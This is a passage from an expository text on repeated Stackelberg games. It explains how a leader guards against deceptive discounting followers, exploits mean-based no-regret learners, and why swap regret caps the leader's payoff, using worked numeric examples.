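The deceptive followers above care only about their payoffs after the leader has finished learning, while a follower who best-responds in each round cares only about that round's payoff. Haghtalab and colleagues study followers in between, who know the leader's algorithm and value a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff in the current round, with γ between 0 and 1.

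The leader can make lying unprofitable by waiting D rounds before it uses any response. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a lie today can then raise the follower's future payoffs by at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ).

The follower therefore never chooses a reply worse than its best one by more than this amount. If γ is 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds limits the loss to about 0.05, and 100 rounds to about 0.0003. If γ is 0.99, the leader has to wait about 1,000 rounds to limit the loss to 0.004.

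The leader also needs a learning algorithm that tolerates small lies by the follower. In the two-by-two game, a follower willing to give up 0.02 in payoff can make its switching point look as low as 0.49 instead of 0.5. A leader who stays slightly below the apparent switching point therefore loses little.

In security games, the regret of Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm grows logarithmically with T, with an added term proportional to 1/(1 − γ). In general finite Stackelberg games, it grows as a power of log T. These guarantees weaken as the follower becomes more patient, and for γ close to 1 the delay may be longer than the game.

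### Followers who can be exploited

A follower may also use a learning algorithm without trying to deceive the leader. Many such algorithms have no regret, meaning that the follower's average payoff eventually comes close to what the best single action would have earned against the leader's past play. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a leader can get arbitrarily close to V(G) per round against any such follower, provided that none of the follower's actions is weakly dominated. The leader repeats a commitment that makes the intended response better for the follower than any other action by a small margin, so the follower can choose other actions in only a vanishing share of rounds.

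But V(G) is not always a ceiling. Multiplicative weights and other popular algorithms are mean-based, meaning that they almost always play an action whose total past payoff is close to the highest. Deng and colleagues show how to exploit them in a game with three follower actions, where ε is small:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

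V(G) is 0. To earn 2 when the follower plays Right, the leader has to play Bottom, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the follower plays Middle.

Now let ε be 0.01, and let the leader play Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 rounds. Over the first half, always playing Left would earn the follower 5, Middle −500 and Right 0, so the follower plays Left and the leader earns 0. In the second half, Left's total falls to 0 after five rounds, and Middle's total doesn't return to 0 until the end of the game. The follower therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the leader earns about 990, or 0.99 per round over the whole game. The follower has no regret, because its total is about 0 and no single action would have earned more.

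The follower does have swap regret, which is the most it could have gained by choosing one replacement for each action and playing it every time it had played that action. Playing Middle every time it played Right would have earned it 495 more. A follower whose average swap regret goes to zero can't be exploited in this way.

Deng and colleagues prove that a leader's long-run average payoff can't exceed the strong Stackelberg value V(G) against a follower with no swap regret. They use the same reasoning as von Stengel and Zamir's bound for correlated equilibria. Without swap regret, each follower action is a best response to the leader's average mixture in the rounds where the follower plays it. The limit also holds against any no-regret follower if the game is zero-sum or the follower has only two actions.

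*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse. If a follower's algorithm doesn't keep swap regret low, there is a game in which the leader can earn a fixed amount more than V(G) per round.

A learning algorithm with low swap regret can still take many rounds to protect the follower. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a game in which the leader gets 1 from (Up, Left) and 0 otherwise, while the follower gets ε from (Up, Right) and 0 otherwise. V(G) is 0, because the follower answers Up with Right. But a follower with an average regret of r ≤ ε may play Left in a fraction r/ε of the rounds. If ε is 0.01 and r is 0.005, the leader can earn 0.5 per round. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the standard guarantee for multiplicative weights only limits regret to about 0.017 per round, which is more than ε, so it doesn't yet protect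 the follower at all. Hartline adds that in game trees, and in games where players have private types, low swap regret isn't enough to hold the leader to V(G).

The leader also cannot always guarantee V(G) when there are several followers. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret followers in which the leader earns strictly less than its SSE value per round. The leader can guarantee only the value it would get if the followers answered its commitment with a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

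A player who chooses a learning algorithm is also making a commitment, and an opponent who knows the algorithm can best-respond to it. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) treat the learner as a leader who knows its own payoffs and the probability of each opponent type, and who wants the algorithm that earns it the most. They find the best no-regret algorithm in polynomial time, although computing the best single commitment against several types is NP-hard. They also cite a 2024 result that for some distributions of opponents, no equilibrium of the repeated game gives the learner its expected SSE value.

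Both players may want to lead. In the two-by-two game, two learners without swap regret end up at (a, c), where each earns 1. The row player could instead commit to playing action a slightly less than half the time, wait for the column player to learn to play d, and earn almost 2.5. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), a pair of such algorithms is stable only if both players earn close to the SSE value they would each get as leader. In this game those values are 2.5 for the row player and 1 for the column player, and no outcome gives both players these amounts, because their payoffs never add up to more than 3.
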